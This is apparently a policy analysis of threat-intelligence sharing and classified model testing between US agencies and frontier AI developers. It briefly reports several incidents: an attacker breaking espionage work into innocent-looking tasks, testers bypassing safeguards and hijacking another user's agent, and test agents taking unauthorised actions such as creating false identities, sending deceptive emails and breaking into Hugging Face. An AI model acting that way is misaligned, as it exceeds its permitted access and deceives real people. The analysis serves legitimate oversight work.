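The trial also gives only weak evidence that the models didn't help. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without, but so few people succeeded in either group that a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.6.

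The partial results favour the models a little more. People with models got further at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, and more of them succeeded at growing cells (69% against 55%), though that difference could be due to chance. On the task involving genetic sequences, the models often produced wrong sequences and suggested the wrong materials. Hong and colleagues think that beginners may lack the knowledge to recognise such mistakes, though the trial didn't test this. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that they learned more from watching someone do the work than from reading instructions.

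The trial may also overstate or understate what a real attacker could do. The researchers supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain without being noticed. But an attacker might have years instead of eight weeks, and would now have much better models. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. They deliberately excluded experienced people, so the trial can't show how much a model would help a trained team or a state. Repeating it with 2026 models would update the evidence on CB-1, but assessments of CB-2 would still depend on expert opinion and intelligence.

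### Exchange so far

Most publicly known cooperation between government and AI developers on biology is testing. In November 2024 the US and British AI safety institutes published joint tests of a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which included biological tasks. In 2025 the British institute tried to get past OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, and both institutes tried to get past Anthropic's safeguard classifiers. The companies announced this work that September. Such tests show a developer where its model or defences are weak, but not necessarily what a hostile weapons programme is looking for.

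In 2024, the Department of Homeland Security published a report on the risks of AI being used in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, which President Biden had requested the year before. Developers can learn about general types of risk from a public report, but not which step in making a weapon a particular group is stuck on. In NSM-25, issued later in 2024, Biden requested a roadmap and pilot project for classified tests, both due after he left office. Agencies could have run the pilot without announcing it, so the lack of an announcement is weak evidence that it never happened.

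Companies also share some information with government. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists biological misuse among seven kinds of activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic says it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate".

The public evidence fits well with Hersman's claim that companies have no standing channel for classified threat information. If OpenAI had such a channel for biology, it would have had less reason to base its most important cut-offs on a survey of 14 people. Hersman's broader statement in July 2026, that "pre-established mechanisms for government-industry information sharing do not exist" for biological risks, is too strong if taken literally. CAISI has testing agreements with developers, the Frontier Model Forum passes information among its members, and Hersman writes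 that such bodies and informal contacts can alert authorities to risks.

Hersman is also a well-placed witness because she used to run the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon agency that counters weapons of mass destruction. But she has left government, and she couldn't describe a secret arrangement in a magazine even if she knew of one. Occasional classified briefings on biology may well have taken place, but they would not be the routine exchange she wants, in which a company with a worrying result knows whom to call.

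The nuclear safeguard classifier is an obvious model for biology, but someone would first have to decide which agency writes the list of warning signs, since several hold relevant knowledge. The list would also be harder to write, because questions that would be alarming in a nuclear conversation could be routine in biology. Hospitals, universities and drug companies ask detailed questions about dangerous germs every day, whereas few people have an innocent reason to ask them about bomb design.

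The law can also discourage sharing of unclassified information. Hersman points out that export controls and nonproliferation laws restrict information that could help others acquire weapons, and that a company can face civil penalties or criminal liability for sharing controlled findings. Under US export rules, sharing such findings with a foreign colleague in California can count as an export to that colleague's country. A developer whose model produces alarming information about a pathogen may therefore decide it is safest to tell no one, including the officials who could judge whether the alarm is justified.

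## Cyber threats

Government and companies share far more information about hacking threats than about biological ones. The Pentagon was sending classified warnings about hackers to defence contractors before OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind existed.

Agencies can check cyber threat information quickly, partly because attacks are so frequent. If an agency sends companies 1,000 hostile network addresses, it can learn within weeks how many appeared in their logs and correct its list. It may take decades to find out whether a warning about a biological weapon was right.

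Most indicators of hacking are also short. An address fits on one line, so an agency can write a useful tear line that leaves out how it found the address.

Threat indicators such as hostile addresses go out of date quickly, which makes an agency more willing to share them but gives it less time to do so. If half of hostile addresses went out of use every ten days, about 81% of a list would still be in use after three days and 23% after three weeks. Practically none would be in use after 243 days, the average wait for a company employee's first Top Secret clearance.

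Companies often see an attack before the government does, because they own most of the networks that hackers use and break into. An AI developer may see even more of an attack than other companies do. If a hacker uses its model, the developer's servers hold a record of the hacker's instructions, which the victim never sees.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on Claude Code, its programming tool. It concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002, was using the tool to spy on roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) confirms a handful of successful intrusions and estimates that the model did 80–90% of the tactical work.

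| Date | Event | Who is known to have had the information |
|---|---|---|
| Before mid-September 2025 | The group begins its campaign | The group |
| Mid-September | Anthropic detects it | Anthropic |
| The next ten days | Anthropic investigates, bans accounts as it finds them and sends warnings | Some of the targets and unnamed authorities |
| 13 November | Anthropic publishes its account | Everyone |
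| 26 November | A House committee asks Anthropic's chief executive to testify | Everyone |
| 17 December | The committee holds a hearing | Everyone |

Anthropic did not say which authorities it told, or on which day it first told them. It also notified "industry partners", but did not name them or say when. A developer not among them would have waited about two months to learn that a state group was using AI models this way.

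Members of Congress seem to have relied on the public account. The letter from the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) cites Anthropic's report and a newspaper article for what happened during the ten days. Senators Hassan and Ernst also drew on the report when they urged National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross to keep coordinating with Congress and other agencies. Intelligence agencies may have known more, since legislators normally cite public sources in public letters.

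The case is good evidence that a company can see an attack early and pass information to the government, but it provides no evidence that the government gave the company information. Anthropic did not explain how it attributed the campaign to China or say whether an agency helped. Nearly everything public about the detection comes from the company.

Classified information might have shortened the campaign. The group broke its work into tasks that each looked legitimate, and Anthropic caught it only because the activity continued. If an agency had known some of the group's addresses or accounts and shared them, Anthropic could have examined those users first, without waiting for a pattern to appear. Even a short delay mattered, because at its peak the group sent Anthropic thousands of requests, often several per second. An agency might also have known whether the group was using other companies'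 models, which Anthropic could not see.

Anthropic now reports more cases like this, and they may have become more common. Malpedia, a German research institute's catalogue of malicious software and hacking groups, lists one group label for the GTG-1002 report and 37 for the report that Anthropic published in September 2026. Some of the 37 may be unrelated to hacking, since the later report also covers other kinds of misuse.

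### Three older schemes

The US government has tried three main ways of giving companies threat information about hackers.

| Scheme | What companies receive | Who sees the secret indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Defence contractors' programme (Pentagon) | Reports and indicators, some of them classified | Cleared staff at the contractor |
| Enhanced Cybersecurity Services (Homeland Security) | Filtered traffic and alerts | Cleared staff at an internet provider |
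| Automated Indicator Sharing (Homeland Security) | A continuous feed that computers can read | Nobody, because the feed is unclassified |

The Pentagon's programme for sharing cyber threat information with defence contractors began as a pilot in the late 2000s. Contractors receive warnings and, in return, report attacks on their own networks. Until 2024, only contractors with a facility clearance could join, and about 1,000 were taking part when the Pentagon relaxed this rule. The change opened the programme to roughly 80,000 contractors, though those without a clearance receive only unclassified information.

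Enhanced Cybersecurity Services grew out of a 2011 trial in which the National Security Agency (NSA) gave secret indicators to internet providers that served defence contractors. The provider keeps the indicators in a secure facility. A customer sends its email and internet address lookups through the provider, which blocks any that match the indicators. The customer learns that the provider has blocked something but never sees the indicators, so it needs no clearance.

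The Washington Post reported in January 2012 that a study for the Pentagon found the trial had detected 52 cases of malicious activity. Only two of these depended on NSA information that the contractors didn't already have.

Two out of 52 is about 4%, but with so few cases the true share could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 13%. The figure also doesn't measure severity, and the two extra cases might have been the worst. The participants were defence contractors with good security teams, and some had been receiving government warnings for years, so a hospital would probably have gained more. Anthropic published no comparison like this for its nuclear safeguard classifier. One would be useful because, as the trial shows, a secret list can work well and still add little to what the recipient knows.

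Homeland Security's inspector general found in 2014 that only about 40 critical infrastructure organisations were using the filtering service, and blamed the slow growth on limited outreach and resources. Staff also reviewed threat information by hand before passing it on, which made the quality of the indicators inconsistent.

Homeland Security launched Automated Indicator Sharing in 2016 under a 2015 information sharing law. It was supposed to be faster and to reach more people. Any participant could send an indicator, and the system would distribute it to all the others. But by mid-2018, about 190 organisations outside the federal government were receiving the feed and only six were contributing to it.

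The inspector general reported in 2020 that most of the indicators lacked the context recipients needed to act on them. A recipient can easily block an address, but hundreds of legitimate websites may share it, and the recipient can't judge whether blocking it is justified without knowing what the attackers use it for. In 2024 the inspector general found that the number of indicators had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022, partly because one important contributor had stopped sharing over security concerns. Participation was at its lowest since 2017.

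A similar feed for frontier developers would have only a few possible contributors, so the loss of one could matter even more. But a small group whose members know one another may more easily notice who isn't contributing. An analyst can also phone five companies to explain an indicator, which isn't possible with 190.

### A filter with secret rules

Like a safeguard classifier trained on secrets, the filtering service lets a company benefit from a secret without reading it, because the matching happens inside a secure facility and only the result leaves. This avoids the last-step problem the cleared engineer faced.

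Customers of the filtering service want protection from outside attackers, who usually can't see which rule caught them. But a user of an AI model may be the attacker, and can work out the rule from repeated refusals.

The agency also loses less if a leaked rule reveals a hostile network address, which is useful for weeks, than if it reveals a bottleneck in making a weapon, which may matter for decades.

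The technical task is also harder. The filtering service compares strings of characters, which takes little computing power, whereas a safeguard classifier has to judge meaning in millions of conversations, each time in the moment before the model answers. Running the classifier in a secure facility would require far more approved hardware than an internet provider needs for a list of addresses.

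The design would therefore work better for checking accounts than conversations. An AI developer could send its customers' network addresses and payment details to a secure facility, where a program would compare them with an agency's list. If 30 of ten million customers matched, the developer's investigators could read those customers' conversations first. An innocent customer would lose some privacy but would not have a request wrongly refused.

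Customers might object if the government received a list of everyone who uses a model. An independent provider could run the comparison, as internet providers do for the filtering service. A cryptographic method called private set intersection could also let the developer and the agency compare lists and learn only which entries they share. The developer would then learn which of its customers are on the agency's list, but the agency might accept that for an address that will be useless next month.

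### Section 4(c) of NSPM-11

In June 2026 Trump told agencies to build closer security ties with AI companies. The instruction is in section 4(c) of NSPM-11, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026). He gave four officials 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies": the Secretary of War, the Secretary of Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the Director of the NSA, acting through the agency's AI Security Center. They were to consult the president's science and technology assistant. The partnerships may include:

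- sharing threat intelligence;
- joint exercises in which testers attack AI systems to find their weaknesses;
- help with vetting staff;
- joint security research that companies can't do alone;
- better physical and cyber security for data centres;
- technical support like that which defence contractors receive.

Paul Nakasone, then head of the NSA and now a member of OpenAI's board, announced the AI Security Center in 2023. He placed it within the part of the agency that already gave defence contractors free security services. The last item on the list could therefore mean extending these services to AI companies, which would be much quicker than creating new ones.

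The officials must develop partnerships, but every item on the list is optional. They could comply by helping one company guard a data centre, without sharing any intelligence. The word "willing" also leaves companies free to decline.

The partnerships in Section 4(c) are supposed to "help secure America's most cutting-edge AI technologies, including from malicious distillation attacks", which means protecting the models from theft and copying rather than preventing misuse more broadly. The GTG-1002 campaign falls outside this purpose because the spies were customers who used Claude against other organisations and did not try to steal it. The section does not forbid an agency from warning a company about such customers, but its text provides little justification for doing so.

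The distinction may matter less for hacking than for biology. A foreign intelligence service that steals models may also use them to attack others, perhaps from the same addresses. A developer given those addresses to protect its weights can also search its customer accounts for them. A developer is much less likely to learn which biology questions are dangerous from a warning about a thief.

Nguyen and Horowitz give another reason for caution about who will benefit. Nguyen describes threat intelligence as one of the incentives the government offers AI companies, alongside large contracts. If officials treat it as a reward, a company in a dispute with the government may receive less, even though misuse of its models would be just as dangerous. The Pentagon has designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company limited military uses of its models. The Secretary of War, who heads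 the Pentagon, is one of the four officials responsible for the partnerships.

Some contact has continued despite the dispute. DiMolfetta cites a New York Times report that the NSA was using versions of Anthropic's Mythos model experimentally in August 2026, under exceptions agreed with the company.

### Since the memorandum

No partnership under section 4(c) had been publicly reported by 7 October 2026. The closest to such a report was a statement on 27 August by the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, that "a lot of conversations" were taking place with frontier model companies. He mainly described the NSA's wish for access to "all the models" and did not say whether the agency was offering threat information in return.

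Starks (2026) reported in *National cyber director* that, two days before the deadline, Cairncross called for deeper collaboration with industry to counter China and protect critical infrastructure. The day after the deadline, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI firms, infrastructure operators and civil society groups. Geller (2026) points out in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that the project does not include the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA inherited both of Homeland Security's older schemes, so the new body may lack the people who know why companies stopped using the automated feed.

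The classified annex to NSPM-11 was due on 3 September. There has been no public report that the White House issued it, but officials have no duty to announce a secret document. Companies might also keep a partnership quiet to hide what the government has told them from foreign intelligence services. The lack of public information is therefore only weak evidence that agencies missed either deadline.

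### Foreign copying of US models

Section 4(c) mentions distillation because the White House had publicly raised the issue two months earlier. In an April memorandum, the White House accused entities based mainly in China of copying American models and promised to share information with developers. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) reports that the White House called the copying "industrial-scale".

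Information about cyber threats is probably the easiest kind of threat information for agencies and AI companies to exchange. The companies are the victims, so they have a commercial reason to act on a warning, and they can act by closing accounts. The warning also need not contain weapons knowledge.

A single fact from an agency could also save a company a lot of investigation. If an agency learned that one reseller had bought most of the fraudulent accounts in a copying campaign and told the company, the company could search its payment records for that reseller.

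The agency might still hesitate, because if it had learned the reseller's name by reading a Chinese company's email, a sudden ban on exactly those accounts could reveal the interception. It could wait until the AI company had some other plausible reason to look at the reseller, but the copying would continue in the meantime. The April promise does not remove this conflict, and there are no public figures on how many warnings agencies have given since.

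### The vulnerability clearinghouse

Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a different kind of exchange, a clearinghouse for information about software flaws. According to the text in the Federal Register, the Treasury had 30 days to form it with AI companies and infrastructure operators that volunteered, and was to consult the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. The order also set up the NSA's classified benchmark for models' hacking abilities.

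The clearinghouse opened on 14 July, twelve days late, under the name Gold Eagle. A White House official told Gold (2026, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*) that it would stop people from wasting effort on the same flaws. AI models can now find flaws so quickly that several companies may report the same one in a single week, while the software's overworked maintainers have time to fix only the worst.

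Gold Eagle collects reports of software flaws, removes duplicates and checks that the flaws are real, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. It then tells the software's makers through an existing disclosure platform at Carnegie Mellon University. The White House has not named the participants, but Cairncross said they include developers of open-source AI models, according to Reuters' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says*.

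A flaw report doesn't identify who might exploit the flaw, but classified intelligence could still help the clearinghouse decide which flaws to fix first. If the NSA knew that a hostile intelligence service was already using a reported flaw, it could ask for that flaw to be fixed first without giving a reason. Engineers often prioritize flaws for ordinary reasons, so the request would reveal much less than a new refusal by an AI model. It is unclear from public descriptions of Gold Eagle whether the NSA does this.

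The NSA's role may also discourage companies from reporting. The agency protects American networks but also breaks into foreign ones, and knowing about an unpatched flaw helps with both. DiMolfetta relays that the NSA has used Mythos to test the defences of US military networks and to assess how well it finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. A company that reports a new flaw may worry that someone will use it before the maker can fix it. A firm rule barring the government from exploiting flaws reported to Gold Eagle would help, though outsiders would struggle to check that agencies followed it. Mondaq advises companies considering taking part to look at how the scheme handles liability and confidentiality.

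### OpenAI's briefings

AI companies have also been teaching officials about their models. Soon after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, OpenAI demonstrated its GPT-5.4-Cyber model to about 50 federal cyber defence staff in Washington. It then began briefing members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance so they could apply for access, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product*.

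Government applicants had to pass the same vetting as OpenAI's commercial customers, so the company decided whether officials with clearances could use its model. This reverses the usual arrangement, in which an agency decides whether a company's engineer may see classified information.

Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, told the audience at a sales demonstration that the company hoped to build channels for sharing threat intelligence across sectors. Her remark suggests that OpenAI considered the existing channels inadequate. It doesn't show that OpenAI was receiving no intelligence, since no one would discuss a secret briefing at such an event.

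The briefings to allies could make later sharing easier. A British or Australian agency that uses the model will learn what it can do, and may recognise when an attacker has used it. The agency could then warn OpenAI directly, provided the warning contained no American secrets.

Developers may also want agencies' help in choosing customers. Government Executive reported that Anthropic was extending early access to Mythos to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. A developer can check that a water utility exists, but an allied agency is more likely to know whether a foreign intelligence service has recruited the utility's network administrator.

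### The AI information sharing centre

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration promised a permanent body for this kind of exchange, the AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC). Industries such as banking and health care already have similar centres, where companies warn one another about attacks. The new one would be the first to cover a technology instead of an industry, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Homeland Security was to set it up with CAISI (the Commerce Department's testing centre) and the National Cyber Director's office.

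Just over six months later, officials were still discussing what the center should be. In February 2026, Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, called the plan a "pre-decisional memo" and said he knew of no launch date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). He wanted to avoid duplicating groups that companies already run. There has been no public report of a launch since.

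The existing centres had raised the same concern within weeks of the plan. *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, the response from the information technology industry's centre, IT-ISAC, argues that existing centres should do this work. IT-ISAC has an interest in keeping the work, but the argument is sensible for ordinary hacking, because a bank that receives a malicious email doesn't need a new organisation merely because a model wrote it.

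The argument is weaker for frontier developers, because the threats they face often come from customers rather than intruders. A centre for banks has no reason to collect suspicious conversations with a model. Developers can already exchange these through the Frontier Model Forum, so an AI-ISAC would add most by including government agencies.

The administration's plan describes a centre that would spread information about AI security threats "across U.S. critical infrastructure sectors", which would mainly help the organisations that hackers attack. The plan does not clearly promise to share classified threat information with AI companies. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) recommends something closer to what developers need, a centre under Homeland Security through which developers and national security agencies would share threat intelligence with each other. Its main concern is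 that an adversary could secretly tamper with a model during training, for example by planting poisoned text in public code that the developer collects. A company might never notice a few hundred bad documents among billions, but an agency watching the people who wrote them could tell the company where to look.

Gold Eagle opened six weeks after Trump ordered it, while the AI-ISAC had no launch date after more than six months. Gold Eagle had a presidential deadline, a narrow task and an existing platform for disclosing flaws. The AI-ISAC had none of these, and its planners also had to settle who would lead it and what it would share.

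## Government tests that keep the secret inside

An agency can use classified information to test a company's AI model without revealing that information to the company. The developer provides the model, cleared officials ask it questions that draw on the classified information, and the developer receives only a result. Biden's 2024 memorandum relied on this method, and in June 2026 Trump made it the government's way of judging how well AI models can hack.

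### How a secret test works

In the forgery example, the specialist at the mint couldn't tell the engineer why questions about curling sheets alarmed her. She could instead write 50 questions about making banknotes, include a few about curling, and try them on the model herself.

She would need to test the model without its safeguards to measure what it can do, and test the version the public will use to find out whether the safeguards work. A version that refuses every question about paper would score zero even if its weights contained the knowledge of exactly how to keep sheets flat, and a thief who stole the weights could get at that knowledge. If the model answers 40 of her questions correctly without safeguards and the public version answers two, the model is dangerous but its safeguards are good. If the public version answers 35, the safeguards are poor.

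The model has to run on a system approved for classified information, which keeps the government tester's questions out of the company's logs. The developer also has to trust the government to protect the model's weights.

After grading the answers, she decides how much to tell the company.

| What goes back | What the developer can do with it | What it reveals about the secret |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Carry on as before | Nothing |
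| Pass or fail | Delay the release or limit who gets the model | Very little |
| A score | The same, and compare the model with earlier ones | Little, unless the developer can submit many versions |
| A category of weakness, such as "paper" | Add protection in that area | Roughly where the secret lies |
| The dangerous answers | Train a safeguard classifier on them | Often the secret itself |
| A suggested fix | Install it | Whatever users can work out from the model's new behaviour |

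Even a test that returns nothing to the company can be useful to the government. If the mint learns that a new model solves the curling problem, it can start redesigning its banknotes before the model comes out.

### CAISI's agreements

Developers usually arrange government testing through an agreement with CAISI. OpenAI and Anthropic made the first agreements in 2024, covering joint safety assessments and research on reducing risks, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. CAISI later renegotiated them to fit the Commerce Secretary's instructions and the AI Action Plan. It added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026.

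*CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement by NIST, CAISI's parent institute, contains most of what is public about the agreements' terms. CAISI may test models before and after release, and developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards. Some of CAISI's first 40 or so evaluations covered advanced models that were still unreleased in May. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, but NIST did not say how many of the evaluations took place in such settings.

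CAISI is responsible for "unclassified evaluations" of risks such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons, according to its web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It does not lead the secret part of the work. The page's title uses the name the administration gave CAISI in the autumn of 2026.

CAISI brings in experts from other government agencies through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). They can take part in evaluations and regularly give feedback on them. For example, an expert who follows foreign weapons programmes might tell CAISI to take seriously a model's answer that CAISI's own chemist thought harmless. CAISI could then warn the developer, but it couldn't pass on the reason.

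### What developers learned in 2025

The best public evidence of what a developer can gain from government testing comes from 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic described their work with CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* reports that CAISI found two new flaws in OpenAI's software agent. OpenAI's engineers at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but the government researchers combined them with a known technique and took over another user's agent in about half of their attempts.

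Government testers also found a general method of getting past Anthropic's safeguards, so serious that the company rebuilt its whole safeguard system instead of patching it. Anthropic and OpenAI had both given the testers extensive material. OpenAI gave the British institute unreleased safeguards, models without guardrails and its internal policy guidance.

In these cases the developers learned enough about the flaws to fix them. But the flaws were in the companies' own products, so the testers could describe them without revealing government secrets. The results are good evidence that government experts can find problems a company misses, but much weaker evidence that a company would get equally useful feedback from a test built on intelligence about a foreign weapons programme.

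### The British institute

Like CAISI, the AI Security Institute belongs to a civilian department and depends on other bodies for secret knowledge. Its clearest public link to British intelligence is through the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. According to the institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the NCSC helped the institute improve its security after an accident during testing.

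The institute had given AI agents internet access to imitate a real attacker's tools, and had turned off important safeguards against hacking. In July 2026 the agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). The agents created false identities and sent deceptive emails. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened its controls on internet access and began to monitor tests as they ran. By 1 October it could resume most of its work.

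The accident shows one risk of handing over unprotected models. It also shows that a government tester can publish an embarrassing failure, including the number of incidents and the models responsible. But the NCSC helped with the institute's security, and we can't infer from that whether British intelligence agencies supply secret test questions.

In the United States, the head of an intelligence agency has a formal role in judging models, while no British intelligence chief is publicly known to have an equivalent one. The US center, CAISI, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

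### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

Before Trump signed the order, officials argued over who should do the secret testing. Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* cites a Washington Post report that spy agencies and the Commerce Department both wanted to do it. Trump gave the NSA the lead role.

Section 3, as published in the Federal Register, gave three officials 60 days from 2 June 2026 to set up the system: the Treasury Secretary, the Secretary of War (acting through the Director of the NSA) and the Secretary of Homeland Security (acting through the Director of CISA). They had to consult the White House and the Commerce Department.

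- **The benchmark.** The three officials must develop and maintain a "classified benchmarking process" that assesses models' advanced cyber capabilities. They must also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
- **The designation.** The Director of the NSA decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology assistant, the Director of CISA and, as appropriate, others from the Department of War.
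- **The results.** Officials share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".
- **Access.** Under a voluntary framework, developers can ask whether a model in development qualifies. They can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", and help to choose those partners.
- **No licence.** Nothing in the section authorises a compulsory licence, permit or advance approval for a new model.

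The order's 30 days come before a model's release to trusted partners, though press reports often describe them as a period before public release. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations in April 2026, so under the order the government's 30 days would have ended before those organisations received it.

An earlier draft allowed 90 days. Trump rejected it hours before a planned signing ceremony because he didn't want to endanger the American lead over China, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the shorter period would let companies take part without delaying their releases. The shorter period also gives officials less time to test and developers less time to fix problems before the partners get the model.

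The phrase "as appropriate" leaves open who decides what a developer may know. In a June 2026 letter, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) interpreted the order as giving that decision to the Director of the NSA. But the order gives the Director only the designation, and makes the three officials jointly responsible for sharing assessments. In practice the NSA's view will probably prevail, since few other officials will understand what a test result reveals about the underlying secret.

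### The unpublished framework

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose the contents or who had seen them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. The next day, officials went through the framework with them and a few other large companies.

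Most of what outsiders know about it comes from Axios' *Scoop*, which quotes unnamed people who attended or heard about that meeting. By their account, a covered frontier model is a closed model that has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework doesn't define "state-of-the-art" or the risks, though the secret threshold may. Several officials from different parts of government review each model, which stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it.

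Access to models is also limited for "employees" during the review. Nolan takes this to mean the developer's own staff, who would then have to stop using an unreleased model for up to a month. That would reduce the risk of a model doing damage before release, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. But if the limit kept out the engineers who repair the model, the company would lose much of the time it had to respond to the test.

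Officials reportedly asked companies to submit models that are close to release. This makes sense for the testers, since an early version may differ greatly from the final product, but it leaves the developer less time to fix any problems they find. If the NSA took 20 of the 30 days to find a problem, the company would have to fix it in 10 days or postpone the release.

The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download, and says that nothing in it restricts them after release. Once an open model is public, the government can test it on government computers without asking anyone, as CAISI has done with several Chinese models. But testing before release matters more for an open model than for a closed one, because the developer can't recall downloaded copies to add a safeguard.

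The NSA's ambitions go beyond the framework. Its deputy director said in August that the agency wanted access to "all the models", which could have meant several things. DiMolfetta points out that the NSA might use a model through the company's service, run it on a government system or use it to test the security of classified networks. The remark did not show that the testing programme was running or that any company had submitted a model through it.

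The NSA has mixed interests when it tests models, as it does with software flaws, because a model that is unusually good at hacking is both a danger to report and a tool to use. A columnist in Semafor's *View* argues that the framework's real use is to give the government a head start on new capabilities, which it would reasonably want to keep private. The order requires rules on how officials may use the models they receive, but the framework containing those rules has not been published.

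### Advantages of secret questions

AI developers train their models on public text, which may include the questions and answers of public tests. A model can then score well from memory. Suppose a model can solve 40% of the tasks in a hacking test without having seen the answers, but has memorised the answers to a random 30% of them. It will get that 30% right, plus 40% of the remaining 70%, for a score of 58%. It would score 40% on unpublished questions.

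A secret test avoids this error. It also lets an agency give successive models the same questions, so a rising score means the models have improved. A developer can't train its model to pass the test or to refuse only the questions on it.

A private company can protect its tests from memorised answers by keeping the questions secret, without any need for classification. The advantage of a classified test is that officials can base it on intelligence. For example, if an informant has told an agency which type of industrial controller a hostile state can't break into, the agency can build a copy and test whether a model can break into it. Nobody outside the agency learns about the informant or the controller.

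The method also avoids the wait for clearances and the last-step problem, because the company's engineers never read the secret. The 2026 order would let an agency test a model within weeks if the agency already had the questions, the computers and enough people to grade the answers.

Secret tests can still leak if a developer takes them often enough. The developer could submit two versions of a model that differ only in how they treat one subject, then compare the scores. This would be very slow with one test of up to 30 days before each release, so an agency has good reason to limit retests.

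### A failed test without an explanation

The method's main weakness is that a developer may not know what to fix. Suppose the mint tells the engineer only that his model failed. The cause might be anything to do with banknotes, a subject he divides into 20 topics, such as ink, paper and printing plates. He could block all 20, but that would annoy artists, printers and historians when only one topic is dangerous.

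If the mint allowed retests, he could instead block half of the topics and see whether the model still failed. Each result would halve the number of possible topics, so five retests would be enough to find one topic among 20. If each took the full 30 days, he would need five months, and the company would probably be preparing another model by then.

After five retests he would know the topic anyway, so an agency that refuses to name it at the start keeps very little secret and delays the repair by months. The agency protects much more by naming the topic ("paper") and withholding the exact problem (curling). NNSA did something similar when it gave Anthropic warning signs of nuclear risk and checked the company's safeguard classifier without explaining every secret behind those signs.

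The agency can also offer to test the fix. If the engineer adds a safeguard that blocks some questions about paper, the specialist can check whether it also blocks her questions about curling, and tell him only whether it works. She should keep some questions secret for these tests, because a safeguard that blocks the questions he knows about may miss all the others.

Sometimes even naming the category of the failure would reveal too much. The developer could then respond to the failure by restricting the whole model, for example by giving it only to vetted organisations. This is workable for hacking, where developers already do it and there are few useful early customers. It would do more harm in biology, which has far more legitimate users.

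A pass can also mislead. Executive Order 14409 covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that stays below its threshold could still give dangerous help with a pathogen. A developer could truthfully tell customers that its model had "passed a classified government test", but many of them would take that to mean more than it does.

### A result that nobody can contest

Critics of public tests regularly find questions with wrong answers or scoring that rejects good answers. Only a few people with security clearances can check a secret test for such mistakes, and they may work for the agency that wrote it.

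Chance can also affect the result. Suppose the threshold is 60% on a benchmark with 50 questions. A model that would get 60% of all possible questions right could easily score from about 46% to 74% on those 50, depending on which ones the testers picked. A developer that knew its model had scored 62% could fairly ask for another test with more questions, but one told only that its model is "covered" doesn't know whether the score was close to the threshold.

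Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, objects that a company can refuse to hand over its model but can't refuse the designation. He is right about the text of the order, but the designation alone imposes no duty. A company could ignore it and release the model without breaking any rule in section 3. The order also creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government, so a developer would have to challenge the designation under some other law.

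The label could still hurt a company if customers, insurers or other officials treated it as a warning. The government also has stronger tools than a voluntary framework, as when Anthropic had to withdraw two models in June 2026. Companies can decline to take part, so Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours limited government, goes too far in calling the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". But a company that depends on government contracts may not feel free to refuse.

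Smaller companies have a different complaint. Only a handful of firms heard the framework explained, and the others don't know whether their models qualify. Some makers of open models told Nolan that being excluded could hurt them, because customers may prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. But exclusion also spares them the work and delay of a review, so whether they lose overall depends on how much buyers care about that apparent approval. A short public statement that review is not an endorsement would reduce the problem without revealing any test questions.

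### The dispute over publication

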